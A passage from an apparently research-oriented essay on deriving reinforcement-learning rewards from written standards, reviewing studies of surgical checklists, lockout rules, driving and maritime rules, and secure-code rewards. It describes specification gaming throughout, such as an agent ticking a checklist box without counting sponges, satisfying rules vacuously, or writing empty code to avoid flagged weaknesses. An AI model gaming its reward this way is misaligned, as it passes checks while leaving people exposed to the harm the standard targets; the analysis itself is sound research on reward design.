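The rule took effect in January 1990, but the fall in deaths in the first row is not good evidence that it worked, because machinery deaths in construction fell almost as fast without it. After adjusting for the economy and the make-up of the workforce, Bulzacchelli and colleagues estimated that the rule had added 0.05 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers, or about seven a year. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.14 to 0.25, so the true effect could easily be zero. The most favourable end of that interval is about 20 fewer deaths a year, whereas OSHA's forecast had implied between 64 and 113 fewer.

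The study's main weakness is that death records don't identify lockout failures, so Bulzacchelli and colleagues had to count all machinery deaths. Earlier research suggested that only 43 to 76% of these involved a failure to control hazardous energy. A rise in other machinery deaths could have hidden a real benefit. The researchers estimated that they had only a 50 to 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as OSHA expected.

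This doesn't mean that locking a switch is useless, because some employers already did it before 1990 and many others ignored the rule afterwards. The rule was still among the OSHA standards most often cited for violations when the study appeared. *Circumstances of fatal lockout/tagout-related injuries in manufacturing* (2008), a later study led by Bulzacchelli, examined accident reports from 1984 to 1997. The CDC, the American public health agency, cites its finding that nobody had attempted a lockout in more than half of 348 cases.

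The difference from wildfire codes may be partly due to when people have to comply. A builder fits a fire-resistant roof once, when officials are most likely to check, and it stays in place for decades. A repair worker has to fit the lock for every repair, often in a hurry and with no inspector nearby.

### A checklist in the operating theatre

The effect of a surgical safety checklist can depend greatly on how people comply with it. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a 19-item list from the World Health Organization at eight hospitals in eight countries. The surgical team pauses before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the theatre. At each pause, staff confirm details aloud, such as the patient's identity, the timing of antibiotics and the count of needles and sponges. They also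 introduce themselves by name and role.

Haynes and colleagues followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The result did not depend on any single hospital. But the only comparison group was earlier patients at the same hospitals, so the researchers could not separate the checklist's effect from improvements that would have happened anyway. As part of the programme, each hospital also had a local leader, support from management, training, and feedback on what its staff had been doing badly, any of which could have saved lives.

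Thousands of hospitals adopted the checklist or expressed interest in it. From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of surgery before adoption with three months after it at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 procedures. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

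This study also had no comparison hospitals without a checklist, and three months may be too short for habits to change. But it was large enough to rule out anything close to the halving in the first study, though not a reduction of 10 or 15%. The odds of death after adoption were 0.91 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). The difference in patients doesn't explain the gap. Ontario's figures included many more minor operations, but even among patients admitted to hospital, who were at higher risk, deaths fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which could also have been chance.

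Compliance figures were much lower in the first study, where the gains were large, than in Ontario, where there was no clear gain. Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals later reported using the checklist in 99 or 100% of operations. In the first study, the researchers recorded whether staff had carried out six safety measures, such as giving antibiotics within the hour before the first cut. Staff did all six for 34.2% of patients before the checklist was introduced and 56.7% afterwards.

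Part of the explanation is probably that the two percentages measure different things. Counting sponges can reveal that one is missing, but a tick beside "sponge count" shows only that someone ticked the box. In Ontario, the person who checked compliance was typically a coordinator on the hospital's own staff, often a theatre nurse, and the hospital had to publish the result. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports on an editorial by Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, who doubted such figures. Even a team that ticks every box honestly can mumble through the introductions without anyone becoming more willing to tell the surgeon that something looks wrong.

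Other studies give some support to this explanation. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes 2012 research in which deaths fell by 15% after a checklist was adopted, and patients did better when staff completed the whole list. However, staff may leave a list unfinished because the patient is in danger, which would make completion look more protective than it is. In another 2012 study, adverse events fell from 23.6% among earlier patients to 15.9% with team training alone, and to 8.2% when the team also used a checklist.

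Another possibility is that the first study overestimated the benefit and Ontario's staff used the list conscientiously. Nearly all the Ontario hospitals ran some kind of education programme, which suggests they did more than hand out forms. We can't tell from the data how much each explanation contributes. Either way, a reward based on reported completion would have given nearly every large hospital in Ontario top marks, even though deaths did not fall significantly.

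### From people to trained agents

A developer might hope to borrow these effect sizes. If California's code prevents a third or more of losses, perhaps an agent that learns to design houses under the code will prevent about as many. The difficulty is that each study measured the average result of the ways in which people happened to comply. If b stands for one way of satisfying a clause, the expected harm is

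H = Σ s(b) × h(b),

where s(b) is the share of compliant cases that use it and h(b) is the harm that follows. Training can change the shares without changing the compliance rate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that counting sponges leaves a risk of one injury per 1,000 operations, and ticking the box without counting leaves a risk of five. If staff always tick the box but count only 90% of the time, they will cause 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 injuries per 1,000 operations. If an agent is rewarded only for the tick, and counting takes time, training may reduce counting to 10%. Injuries then rise to 4.6 per 1,000. Recorded compliance is 100% in both cases, and a study of the staff would not have revealed this risk.

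People usually comply in ways that keep much of a standard's benefit, because they share its purpose and make only a moderate effort to satisfy its text. A nurse who skips the count still doesn't want to leave a sponge inside a patient. A builder who wants a cheap Class A roof picks one from a catalogue, and is unlikely to spend years searching for a material that passes the 90-minute test but burns in a real fire. Companies sometimes put more effort into satisfying the text, as when car makers design for a published crash test. Bulzacchelli and colleagues suspect that many employers do only the minimum the lockout rule requires, but the people it applies to still don't want a colleague to be killed. An agent trained only on the reward may share none of these concerns, like the car trained only on a following-distance rule, and it may find methods that no builder or nurse would think of.

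The human figures could also be too low an estimate of how much harm the standard would prevent among agents. Workers often died because nobody attempted a lockout, but an agent that lost reward whenever it omitted the lock might almost never omit it. This benefit depends on the checker observing the lock itself and not a report that someone had fitted it. The effect sizes for people therefore set neither an upper nor a lower limit for agents.

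Evidence about physical causes carries over better. If a program chooses the same kind of ember-resistant roof that a person would, the roof still protects the house. The wildfire study therefore gives a developer good reason to think the clause contains useful knowledge, but not that an agent will satisfy it in a useful way. To find that out, the developer needs a held-out check on the trained agent's own work. The wildfires were such a check for California's builders, because they had to satisfy a laboratory test and a building inspector but could not adjust their designs to the fires that later reached their houses.

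## Turning a written standard into a reward

Before a developer can train an agent on a written standard, someone has to choose the clauses, rewrite each one (such as "leave enough space") as a condition that a machine can test, find a source for every fact the condition mentions, score the agent's behaviour on each clause, and combine the scores into one reward. Each step involves decisions that the standards body did not make.

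### Three rules from the Highway Code

Dagda and colleagues took all of these steps for a driving model. The model receives an image from a front-facing camera, readings such as the car's speed, and an instruction such as "turn left". It outputs throttle from 0 to 1 and steering from −1 to 1. It first learned from about 20,000 images to imitate a conventional rule-based program that drove in CARLA, a driving simulator. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train it to comply with three provisions: Rule 125 on adapting speed to the conditions, Rule 126 on following distance, and the rules that give priority to pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, which Dagda and colleagues call Rule H.

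Rule 125 advises drivers to suit their speed to the road, the traffic and the weather, but a program needs a figure to compare the speed with. Dagda and colleagues set a separate limit for each kind of condition and use the lowest:

desired speed = min(layout limit, road-user limit, weather limit, visibility limit).

For Rule 126, they start with a base stopping distance and multiply it by the largest of four factors:

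required gap = base stopping distance × max(traffic, visibility, road, vehicle).

As an invented example, suppose the base distance is 30 metres and the factors are 2 for a wet road and 1.5 for fog. On a wet and foggy road, this formula requires 60 metres, while multiplying the two factors together would require 90. Rule 126 could be read either way, but the reward can use only one formula.

Rule H applies in a few listed situations, such as when a pedestrian is waiting at a zebra crossing or crossing a road that the car is turning into. The car complies if its next action begins to slow it down. This is easier to test than whether the pedestrian gets across safely, but a car could pass the test and still fail to give way.

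The conditions mention wet roads, pedestrians and crossings, so the checker needs data on them. The car's speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead come from the simulator's records. For the rest, a second model, which stays fixed during training, converts each image into a list of true or false statements. A logic program called PyReason then works out which rules apply. If the second model fails to detect a pedestrian, Rule H doesn't apply, and the agent gets no penalty for driving on.

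To score an action without running the simulator, the checker uses a simple formula for vehicle motion to predict the car's state a short time later. It then scores each rule −1 if the action violates it, 0 if the rule doesn't apply and +1 if the action satisfies it. A gap one metre too short scores −1, the same as almost no gap at all.

If n rules apply and the action satisfies k of them, the rule part of the reward is

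R_rule = (sum of the scores) ÷ n + 0.05 × k ÷ n.

The full reward subtracts an imitation penalty, which is the squared distance between the model's action a and the action a* that the demonstration program took in the same situation:

R = R_rule − ‖a − a*‖².

Each applicable rule scores −1 or +1, so the first formula simplifies to R_rule = 2.05 × k ÷ n − 1. When only one rule applies, the reward is 1.05 if the model obeys it and −1 if the model breaks it. If the demonstration program used a throttle of 0.6 and the model uses 0.1 with the same steering, the penalty is (0.6 − 0.1)² = 0.25.

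These numbers determine when the model should depart from the demonstrations. The penalty for changing only the throttle is at most 1. When one or two rules apply, satisfying one more adds at least 1.025, so easing off always raises the reward if it is enough to comply. When all three apply, satisfying one more adds only 0.68, which is less than the penalty for a throttle change of more than about 0.83. This difference results from averaging the scores. Nothing in the Highway Code suggests that a driver's duty to give way should count for less when two other rules also apply.

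The reward contains no term for completing a journey, driving smoothly or keeping passengers comfortable. Only the imitation penalty keeps this model from ending up like the parked car in the first section, and that penalty comes from demonstrations, not from the Code.

During training, the model generates four candidate actions for each image, and the training method makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Dagda and colleagues compared three versions of this method. The most successful, Dr. GRPO, was the only one without a penalty for moving away from the imitation-trained model.

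### What the training changed

Dagda and colleagues tested the models on about 3,600 images that they had kept out of training. The share of rule checks that the model passed rose from 92.9% after imitation to 97.6% with Dr. GRPO. The average scores for each rule, counting only images where the rule applied, were:

| Rule | After imitation | After training on the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Safe speed | 0.92 | 1.00 |
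| Following distance | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Road-user priority | −1.00 | 1.00 |

A score of −1 means that the model broke the rule every time. So after imitation, it never slowed for a pedestrian who had priority, yet it still passed 92.9% of all checks because the other rules came up much more often. An agent can have a high overall pass rate and still fail the most important rule.

Most of the improvement in safe speed came on icy roads, where compliance rose from 43.6% to 100%. Nearly all of the improvement must have come from something other than Rule 125, because when Dagda and colleagues removed that rule from the reward and trained again, the model broke it in only 0.2% of cases, compared with 0.1% when the rule was included. The rule made little difference even though this looks like the best case for a standard-based reward, in which a clause supplies knowledge that the demonstrations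 lack. Dagda and colleagues explain that the demonstrations did not always comply with the rules, so a model that imitated them well would reproduce their faults. One possible source of the improvement is the imitation penalty, since the average throttle error also fell, from 47% to 19%. A run with the imitation penalty and no rules would have helped to separate the two effects, but the comparison removed only one rule at a time.

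Rewarding Rule H clearly mattered, because violations rose from zero to 6.1% without it. But violations also rose to 5.4% when Dagda and colleagues removed the speed rule and to 4.4% when they removed the following-distance rule, even though Rule H was still in the reward both times. Dagda and colleagues describe the side effects of removing the following-distance rule as marginal, which is hard to reconcile with the rise to 4.4%. The perfect score on priority may depend on the particular combination of rules, and it is unclear why.

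Compliance with the following-distance rule barely improved, from 87% to 90% of the images where the rule applied (scores of 0.75 and 0.80). Dagda and colleagues point out that the gap depends on what other vehicles do, which makes it harder to learn than a speed limit. The method may also have made the rule harder to learn, because a recorded image fixes the gap at the start. If the car is already much too close, no action can restore the distance within a moment, so all four candidates receive −1 for the rule and the model can't learn the rule by comparing them.

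The model trained with Dr. GRPO also braked more often on straight roads, in 38.7% of cases, compared with about 30% for the models trained with the other two versions. It accelerated in 4% of cases, compared with about 10% for the others. All three models had trained on the rules, so the figures don't measure how much the rules themselves increased braking.

Dagda and colleagues see the extra braking as a reason for the better compliance. That is plausible, since the other two models scored only 0.88 on road-user priority. But all three conditions can reward slowing down, and none penalises a car for going too slowly, so the model may have learned to brake whenever in doubt. Its throttle settings were slightly closer to the demonstrations than those of the other two models, which is evidence against indiscriminate braking, though an average can hide a lot of it. It would help to know how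 often each model braked when no rule applied, and what counts as braking, given that the model controls only the throttle and the steering.

The tests can't settle this because they were offline. The model predicted the next five actions from recorded data but never drove the car, so its decisions had no effect on what happened next. The tests couldn't show whether needless braking on a fast road would cause a rear-end collision, or whether driving too slowly would keep the car from arriving. The compliance scores were also calculated from the same conditions as the reward, so any mistake in those conditions would affect both.

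### The rule of the road at sea

The rules for avoiding collisions between ships are in some ways better suited to a reward. The 1972 international collision regulations classify meetings between two power-driven ships on the open sea as crossing, head-on or overtaking, and determine which ship must give way and which must hold its course and speed.

Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, wrote these rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must be true at various times. With their values filled in, the rule for a ship that has to give way in a crossing is roughly

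G(crossing → F₀₋₁₃₀(turn) and F₆₀₋₂₀₀(clear)).

G means "at all times", and F means "at some moment within the given range of seconds from now". If two ships stay on crossing courses for a 60-second reaction time, the ship that gives way must turn by at least 20 degrees within 130 seconds. At some moment between 60 and 200 seconds, the two ships must no longer be on course to collide.

The turn has to be large enough for the other ship to notice. The 20-degree figure is one interpretation of that requirement, and the time limits are also interpretations. Krasowski and Althoff had to tune such values by hand so that a ship could satisfy all the rules. If the program detected a crossing too late, for instance, a ship might end up in an emergency while still giving way correctly.

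Other parts of the regulations were not detailed enough to formalise. A ship in imminent danger must minimise the risk of collision, but the regulations don't define what this means, so Krasowski and Althoff designed three emergency manoeuvres themselves. They did not claim to have verified that these manoeuvres minimise risk. The regulations can also conflict when three ships meet, because a ship may have to hold its course for one neighbour and turn for another, so the experiments involved only two ships.

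Krasowski and Althoff trained three kinds of agent. All of them gained reward for reaching a destination and lost it for collisions. The second kind also had a penalty meant to encourage compliance with the regulations, and the third had this penalty but could choose only actions that a program had verified as compliant. In simulated encounters designed to be dangerous, the results were:

| Agent | Reached destination | Collided | Rule violations per trip |
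|---|---|---|---|
| No rule penalty | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 |
| Rule penalty | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| Rule penalty, verified actions only | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |

In 49 encounters based on recorded traffic, agents with the penalty broke the rules slightly more often than agents without it (0.82 times per trip against 0.75). This doesn't show that rewarding compliance with a standard hardly works, because the penalty did not come from the formal rules. Krasowski and Althoff took it from earlier research to represent common practice, and it depends on the distance, bearing and approach speed of the other ship. An agent can reduce it by staying away from other ships, whether or not it turns in the required direction. A reward term labelled "rules" may thus be only loosely connected to any clause of the standard.

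The third agent never violated a formal rule because the program blocked every action that would have broken one. The absence of collisions is more informative, because it suggests that the formal rules and the emergency manoeuvres together achieved the regulations' purpose, at least between two simulated ships. The restriction worked much better when the agent trained with it. Agents that trained without the restriction and had it applied only afterwards reached their destinations in fewer than half of the simulated encounters.

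### Obeying a rule that never applies

Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, put the formal rules into the reward. Their agent receives a fixed penalty whenever it breaks one of three give-way rules. Six other reward terms cover progress towards the destination, arrival, heading, speed, smooth control and keeping clear of the other ship's protected zone.

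All three rules have the form "if an encounter occurs, then give way". By the ordinary logic of "if", a ship that has no encounter satisfies the rule. In tests with random traffic, an agent that Müller and colleagues trained in the usual way complied in 95.7% of scenarios. But the rules applied in only 21% of them, and within that group the agent complied in 78.3%. The high figure is mostly made up of the 79% of scenarios in which no rule applied:

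0.79 + 0.21 × 0.783 = 0.954,

which matches the reported 95.7% apart from the effects of averaging over ten training runs. Dagda and colleagues avoid the problem in their reward by giving inapplicable rules a score of 0 and leaving them out of the average.

An agent that rarely has to give way gets little practice at it, and real traffic data contain few dangerous encounters. Müller and colleagues therefore added a step called falsification. Before each round of training, a program looks for movements of the other ship that would make the current agent break a rule. The other ship must also obey the regulations, so that any violation is the agent's fault.

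A verdict of "complied" or "violated" is too crude to show whether the search is getting closer to a violation. Müller and colleagues therefore measure the margin on each condition in units of time. For example, if a ship has turned 5 degrees less than required, the margin is roughly the time it would need to turn those 5 degrees at its fastest rate. While no rule applies, the program changes the other ship's movements to bring an encounter closer. Once a rule applies, it tries to shrink the agent's margin until the agent fails.

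In random traffic, compliance in encounters where a rule applied rose from 78.3% to between 89.2% and 90.0%, depending on the search method. In a harder set of scenarios, drawn from those the searches had produced, the conventionally trained agent complied in only 35.9% of such encounters, while the agents trained on scenarios of that kind complied in 72 to 73%. The harder set somewhat favours those agents because of their training, but the random traffic results don't have this bias.

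Compliance improved, but the share of trips in random traffic that reached the destination fell from 75.1% to about 45%. Müller and colleagues observed wider evasive turns, especially in crossing and overtaking, and describe a trade-off between compliance and arrival. All the agents had the same reward, clauses and thresholds, and differed only in their training scenarios. The choice of scenarios therefore had a large effect on how the agent balanced compliance against arrival, although the regulations don't specify what an agent should practise. Müller and colleagues had tuned the training settings for the conventional agent and reused them for the rest, so better settings might recover some of the lost arrivals.

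### Code without listed weaknesses

For secure code, the checker is the hardest part of the reward to build, because few weaknesses in the CWE list are as easy to detect as a call to gets().

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for not using static analysers, which look for flaws in code without running it, to compute the reward. Each analyser covers only a fixed set of weaknesses and programming languages. The best ones are also slow, and training may need to check thousands of programs at every step. Finally, many accept only code that compiles, but a training task may require a single function that can't compile on its own.

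Wu and colleagues instead trained a language model with eight billion parameters to check the code. They built 24,000 programming tasks, covering 24 types of weakness and five languages, and designed each task to elicit one weakness in the agent's code. The checker receives the code and the name of that weakness, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. Naming the weakness made the verdicts more accurate, and it probably also makes the checker less likely to penalise an unrelated flaw in the same code.

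Across four sets of test cases, the checker found 81% of the vulnerable programs, and 59% of the programs it flagged were vulnerable. It balanced these two measures better than the other models Wu and colleagues compared, including much larger commercial ones. But if it performed equally well during training, it would have rewarded about one in five vulnerable programs as secure, and about two in five of the programs it flagged would have been secure. A static analyser also makes errors, but they follow from fixed rules that a programmer can look up.

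An agent can avoid every listed weakness by writing nothing. Wu and colleagues anticipated this and added two terms that compare the new code with what the agent wrote for the same task before training. The reward is

r = f + v + l + v × l × (1 + s).

The term f is 1 if the code is correctly formatted, and v is 2 if the checker classifies it as secure and 0 otherwise. The length term l is 1 if the code is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original, −0.5 if it is between 30% and 50% shorter, and −2 if it is more than 50% shorter or longer. The term s measures how similar the structure is, from 0 to 1.

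A secure program with about the original length and a similarity of 0.8 earns 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.8 = 7.6. A vulnerable program of the same length earns 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2. An empty answer in the right format counts as secure, but it earns 1 + 2 − 2 + 2 × (−2) × 1 = −3. With only the terms for format and security, the empty answer would have earned 3 and the vulnerable program 1.

The reward includes no test of whether the code works. Wu and colleagues considered writing tests for so many tasks too expensive, so they used length and structure as proxies. They measured the results on separate benchmarks, using a combined score that gives a program credit only if it is secure, and only to the extent that it works. For the agent based on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model, this score rose from 32.5% to 35.8%. Two earlier methods reduced it to about 20%, mainly because the code worked less often.

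On the one benchmark that ran tests on the secured code, the change in the combined score across three models ranged from a gain of 3.9 percentage points to a loss of 0.9, so the gains were real for some models but modest. The other benchmark used a language model to judge whether the code worked. Wu and colleagues also tried removing each term from the reward. Without the structure term, security rose by 2 points and functionality fell by 5.6, yet the combined score was half a point higher. The CWE doesn't specify how much working code a developer should give up for security, so it can't be used to decide whether that result is better.

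Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, used a static analyser after all. Bandit, which flags risky constructs in the Python language, supplied the security part of a reward with the formula

R = 0.6 × functionality + 0.4 × security.

Bandit flagged nothing in any of the programs in the evaluation, so every agent received the full security score of 1.0, even though most of the programs were useless. Each agent's average reward was 0.40 or 0.41, of which security contributed 0.40. One agent wrote valid Python for only 15% of the tasks. The best agent wrote it for 60% and passed at least one test on only one task out of 20.

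This was a pilot study with 20 tasks per agent, and Sijwali and Saha present it as one. It can't show whether Bandit would make a good checker, because puzzles from programming competitions give an agent few reasons to write insecure code. In their earlier trials of three untrained models on similar puzzles, between 96% and nearly 100% of the programs were already free of security warnings. The agents could therefore earn their security points without learning to avoid insecure code.

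### What the standard leaves to the designer

A published text was the starting point for each of these systems, but the people who built them made at least four further kinds of choice:

| Task | Clauses | Thresholds | Weights | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Three provisions of the Highway Code | A speed limit and a distance factor for each condition | Equal for all rules that apply; 1 for imitation | A vision-language model, a logic program and a motion formula |
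| Ships, with verified actions | Five rules, for two ships only | A 20-degree turn; 60 seconds to react and 70 to turn | 50 points gained for arrival and 50 lost for a collision | A program that verifies actions in advance |
| Ships, with a search for violations | Three give-way rules | A 20-degree turn; 60 seconds to react and 75 to turn | Seven terms with weights set by the designers | A program that tests each encounter afterwards |
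| Code, with a trained checker | 24 types of weakness | Limits on changes in length | 2 points for a secure verdict, more if length and structure are right | A language model trained for the purpose |
| Code, with a static analyser | The constructs that Bandit flags | A scale that converts warnings into a score | 0.6 for functionality and 0.4 for security | Bandit |

The two maritime systems show how easily a threshold can change even when the regulations do not. Müller and colleagues adopted the rules and parameters of Krasowski and Althoff, and Krasowski worked on both projects, but the time allowed for a turn went from 70 seconds to 75. This is probably because the first simulation advances in steps of 10 seconds and the second in steps of 15, and 70 is not a multiple of 15. The five-second difference will rarely matter at sea, but it means that a ship that completes its turn after 133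 seconds breaks the crossing rule in the first system and obeys it in the second.

Designers can also narrow a clause until it has no effect. The collision regulations require a safe speed, and Krasowski and Althoff left this rule out because their simulated ship can't exceed its maximum speed. That is reasonable for two ships in open water with perfect information about each other, but it wouldn't be in fog, where a safe speed may be far below the maximum.

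The standard rules out some options. In a head-on or crossing encounter, a ship that has to give way must turn right, so a designer who follows the regulations can't reward a left turn, even if left turns avoid more collisions in the simulator. The regulations don't specify a direction for overtaking, so Krasowski and Althoff chose one based on the headings of the two ships. A designer working without a standard, as with most hand-tuned driving rewards, has to settle all of these questions. The regulations settle some of them, and the table lists the rest.

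The designer perhaps has the most freedom left in choosing weights, because a clause defines compliance but not how much other success would offset a violation. Every reward in the table also needs terms from outside the standard, such as arrival, imitation or working code, to keep the agent useful. For example, Krasowski and Althoff deduct 40 points when a ship stops, which addresses the same problem as the parked car but isn't in the regulations.

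Even when a clause gives an exact number, the designer must still choose how large the penalty for violating it should be. Abbas, Mehak and colleagues (2024), in *Safety-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Cobots*, trained a robot arm to pick up a cube and took a limit of 250 millimetres per second from ISO 10218, an international safety standard for industrial robots. The arm gained 5 points for gripping the cube, lost 5 for hitting its surroundings and lost 0.5, a tenth of the reward for a grip, if it exceeded the speed limit in a collision. Abbas and colleagues chose these values by trying various ranges. The new reward reduced violations overall, but the arm tended to break the speed limit more often than one trained without the safety terms, possibly because it made more successful attempts to reach the cube.

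## Outside checking and reward drift

The argument for standard-based rewards also depends on two premises, that outsiders can check a standard and that it drifts less than a hand-tuned reward. Both are plausible for the text of a clause. But designers have to add thresholds, weights and a checker to turn that text into a reward, so the premises need to hold for those additions too.

### Four meanings of "checkable"

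People can mean at least four things when they call a requirement checkable:

- The text is public, so anyone can read the requirement.
- The test method is fixed, so everyone applies the same procedure and threshold.
- Someone other than the developer can run the test, which takes access to the checker and to a record of what the agent did.
- Repeated runs agree, so the same behaviour gets the same verdict each time.

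The public CWE entry on the C function gets() has all four properties, because anyone with the source code can search for the function's name and will always get the same result. Ontario's surgical checklists were also public, but the hospitals' own staff recorded whether teams had used them, and nobody else could repeat the observation after the operation.

A reward can also have a public text but none of the other properties. Suppose a developer rewards code that avoids a weakness on the CWE list, and uses a language model to check for it. Anyone can read the list, but the verdict also depends on the model, its version and its instructions. If the developer keeps those private, critics can't run the test or find out whether it has changed.

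The verdicts may not repeat even when all the details are fixed. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), Yorke had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the comparison with the same answers, instructions and model version, at the model's least random output setting. The overall score changed by about one point, but the result (win, tie or loss) changed for 21.2% of prompts. Under instructions that put accuracy first, the share of prompts whose result changed was 6.7 percentage points higher, and the overall score again barely changed.

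An agent in training learns from thousands of verdicts, so random changes in them partly cancel out. These changes matter more to an outsider who disputes a single verdict, because a second run may well give a different one.

Narrow questions help a model grade consistently. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a model graded answers about computer code against short, self-contained requirements and gave the same verdict in all five runs on 99.2% of 510 items. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) found that the verdict changed at least once in five runs on 2% of items when a stronger model had written the requirements, and on 9% when a weaker one had. A model-based checker should therefore judge clauses that set a single condition more reliably than general duties.

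Small rates of disagreement add up if a reward depends on passing every clause. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, raises this concern about its own grading, because one changed item can reverse the decision on a whole submission. If each clause independently has a 2% chance of an unstable verdict, a set of 20 has a 33% chance of containing at least one. At 9% per clause, the chance is 85%. The overall result will change less often than that, since an unstable clause makes no difference when the agent clearly fails another one.

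It is easy to lose track of which version of a model is doing the grading. The main runs in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) requested the "latest" version of a grading model and did not log which version was used. A separate test on the same day found only one version in use, so the results were probably unaffected, but if a developer trained an agent this way for months, the reward could change without anyone deciding to change it. Changing the prompt can cause the same problem. *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026) reports that a model's ratings scored only 0.09 for stability, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and traces the low score to a change in the prompt between runs.

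A repeatable verdict can still be wrong, so *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures agreement with people separately from repeatability. A hand-tuned reward written as a formula gives the same number every time, so an outsider who has the code can check it more easily than a public clause that a language model interprets.

### How a reward drifts

Suppose a designer rewards a car for each metre it moves closer to the station and deducts points for a crash. The trained car brakes violently, so the designer adds a penalty for hard braking and trains again. Now the car slows down so early that it holds up traffic. The designer adds a bonus for keeping close to the speed limit, and the next car takes bends too fast. A penalty for sharp steering fixes that, but the next car doesn't pull out around a parked van, so the designer halves the penalty.

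In this example of reward drift, the designer's goal hasn't changed, but the reward has three new terms. Their weights reflect how a few particular agents, all trained with one algorithm for a certain length of time, happened to respond.

Every revision was sensible, and the braking penalty fixed a real omission if passenger comfort was always part of the objective. Knox and colleagues also accept that designers can choose shaping terms by trial and error if they keep them separate from the true reward, because those terms are training aids. But they suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the agents they watched while tuning the reward. If so, the final agent optimises the reward harder than any agent the designer tested it on.

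A learned reward model can go wrong without drifting. It predicts which behaviour people would prefer, based on comparisons they have already made. As training changes the agent, its behaviour becomes less like the examples people compared, so the model's predictions become less reliable even though the reward hasn't changed. Freezing the reward prevents drift but not this staleness. The usual remedy is to collect new comparisons and retrain the model, which changes the reward.

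If developers use a learned model to check compliance with a clause of a standard and keep updating the model, the reward may drift even though the clause stays the same. If they freeze the model, it may become outdated as the agent's behaviour changes. An ordinary program that measures following distance doesn't become outdated in this way, because it doesn't rely on examples of earlier behaviour, though the agent may still find a way to game it.

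### Driving rewards before 2021

Knox and colleagues applied eight sanity checks to published rewards for self-driving cars. Their survey, which first appeared in 2021, covers 19 publications, ten of them in detail. Some results cover fewer publications because the others lacked the necessary information.

| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewarding means instead of outcomes | 13 of 19, plus two arguable cases |
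| Ranking trips in an order people would reject | 7 of 9 scored a crash halfway above staying parked |
| Tolerating too much risk | 9 of 9 accepted more crashes than the estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 |
| Loopholes that an agent had learned | No disastrous ones, but one car always tried to stay in the centre of the track |
| Missing considerations | 10 of 10 |
| Counting the same outcome twice | No count |
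| Tuning by trial and error | 8 of 8 whose designers described the process |
| Incomplete description of the training problem | 9 of 10 |

Even the most cautious of the nine rewards would have favoured driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. The estimate for the teenager is rough, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Knox and colleagues also acknowledge that the finding on missing considerations is subjective. These caveats don't change the general result that rewards in respected publications had serious flaws.

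The survey included no standard-based rewards for comparison, so it can't show that a traffic code would have done better. Designers using a code might have noticed considerations they had left out. But the code would not have specified how many points to deduct for a crash, and the ranking and the tolerance of risk depend on that number. Rewards based on prescriptive clauses would have made the most common shaping problem worse, because they reward means rather than ends by design.

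Only one of the ten publications fully described its reward and the settings that determine what the reward encourages, such as when a trip ends (last row of the table). Knox and colleagues got the missing details by writing to the authors. An outsider who had only the publications could not have repeated most of the survey's calculations.

### Experts and a hungry agent

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues examined how trial and error affects reward design. They surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

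The experiments used a task with a known objective. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The objective is to avoid being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

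Booth and colleagues trained ten agents with each of 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed. They then changed one training setting and ranked the rewards again. Ignoring ties, the correlation between two such rankings is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs.

A value of 1 means the rankings were identical, and 0 means they were unrelated. The four comparisons gave values from 0.04 to 0.12, so two rewards picked at random kept their order only 52 to 56% of the time.

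One of the settings was the discount factor, which determines how much a reward loses value with each step of delay. Agents trained on one reward stayed fed for about 94,000 steps over all of training with a factor of 0.8, but for about 12,600 with 0.99. Changing the learning algorithm had similar effects. The rankings of 107 expert-written rewards were at most weakly correlated for five of the six pairs of algorithms, and the highest correlation was 0.25.

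These results probably overstate the problem somewhat. Booth and colleagues counted fed steps throughout training, so a reward that taught good behaviour slowly would rank low. Most of the 5,196 rewards were also mechanical combinations of numbers that no expert would have proposed. But if rewards with just four numbers can be this sensitive to the training method, a driving reward with dozens could easily be too.

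Next, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward for the same task. They tried about four rewards each. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 final rewards encoded the task correctly, meaning the best policy under the reward was also best for the true objective. When food and water were in opposite corners, only 14 did, so the other 16 experts (53%) had submitted a reward that would encourage the wrong behaviour in some layouts.

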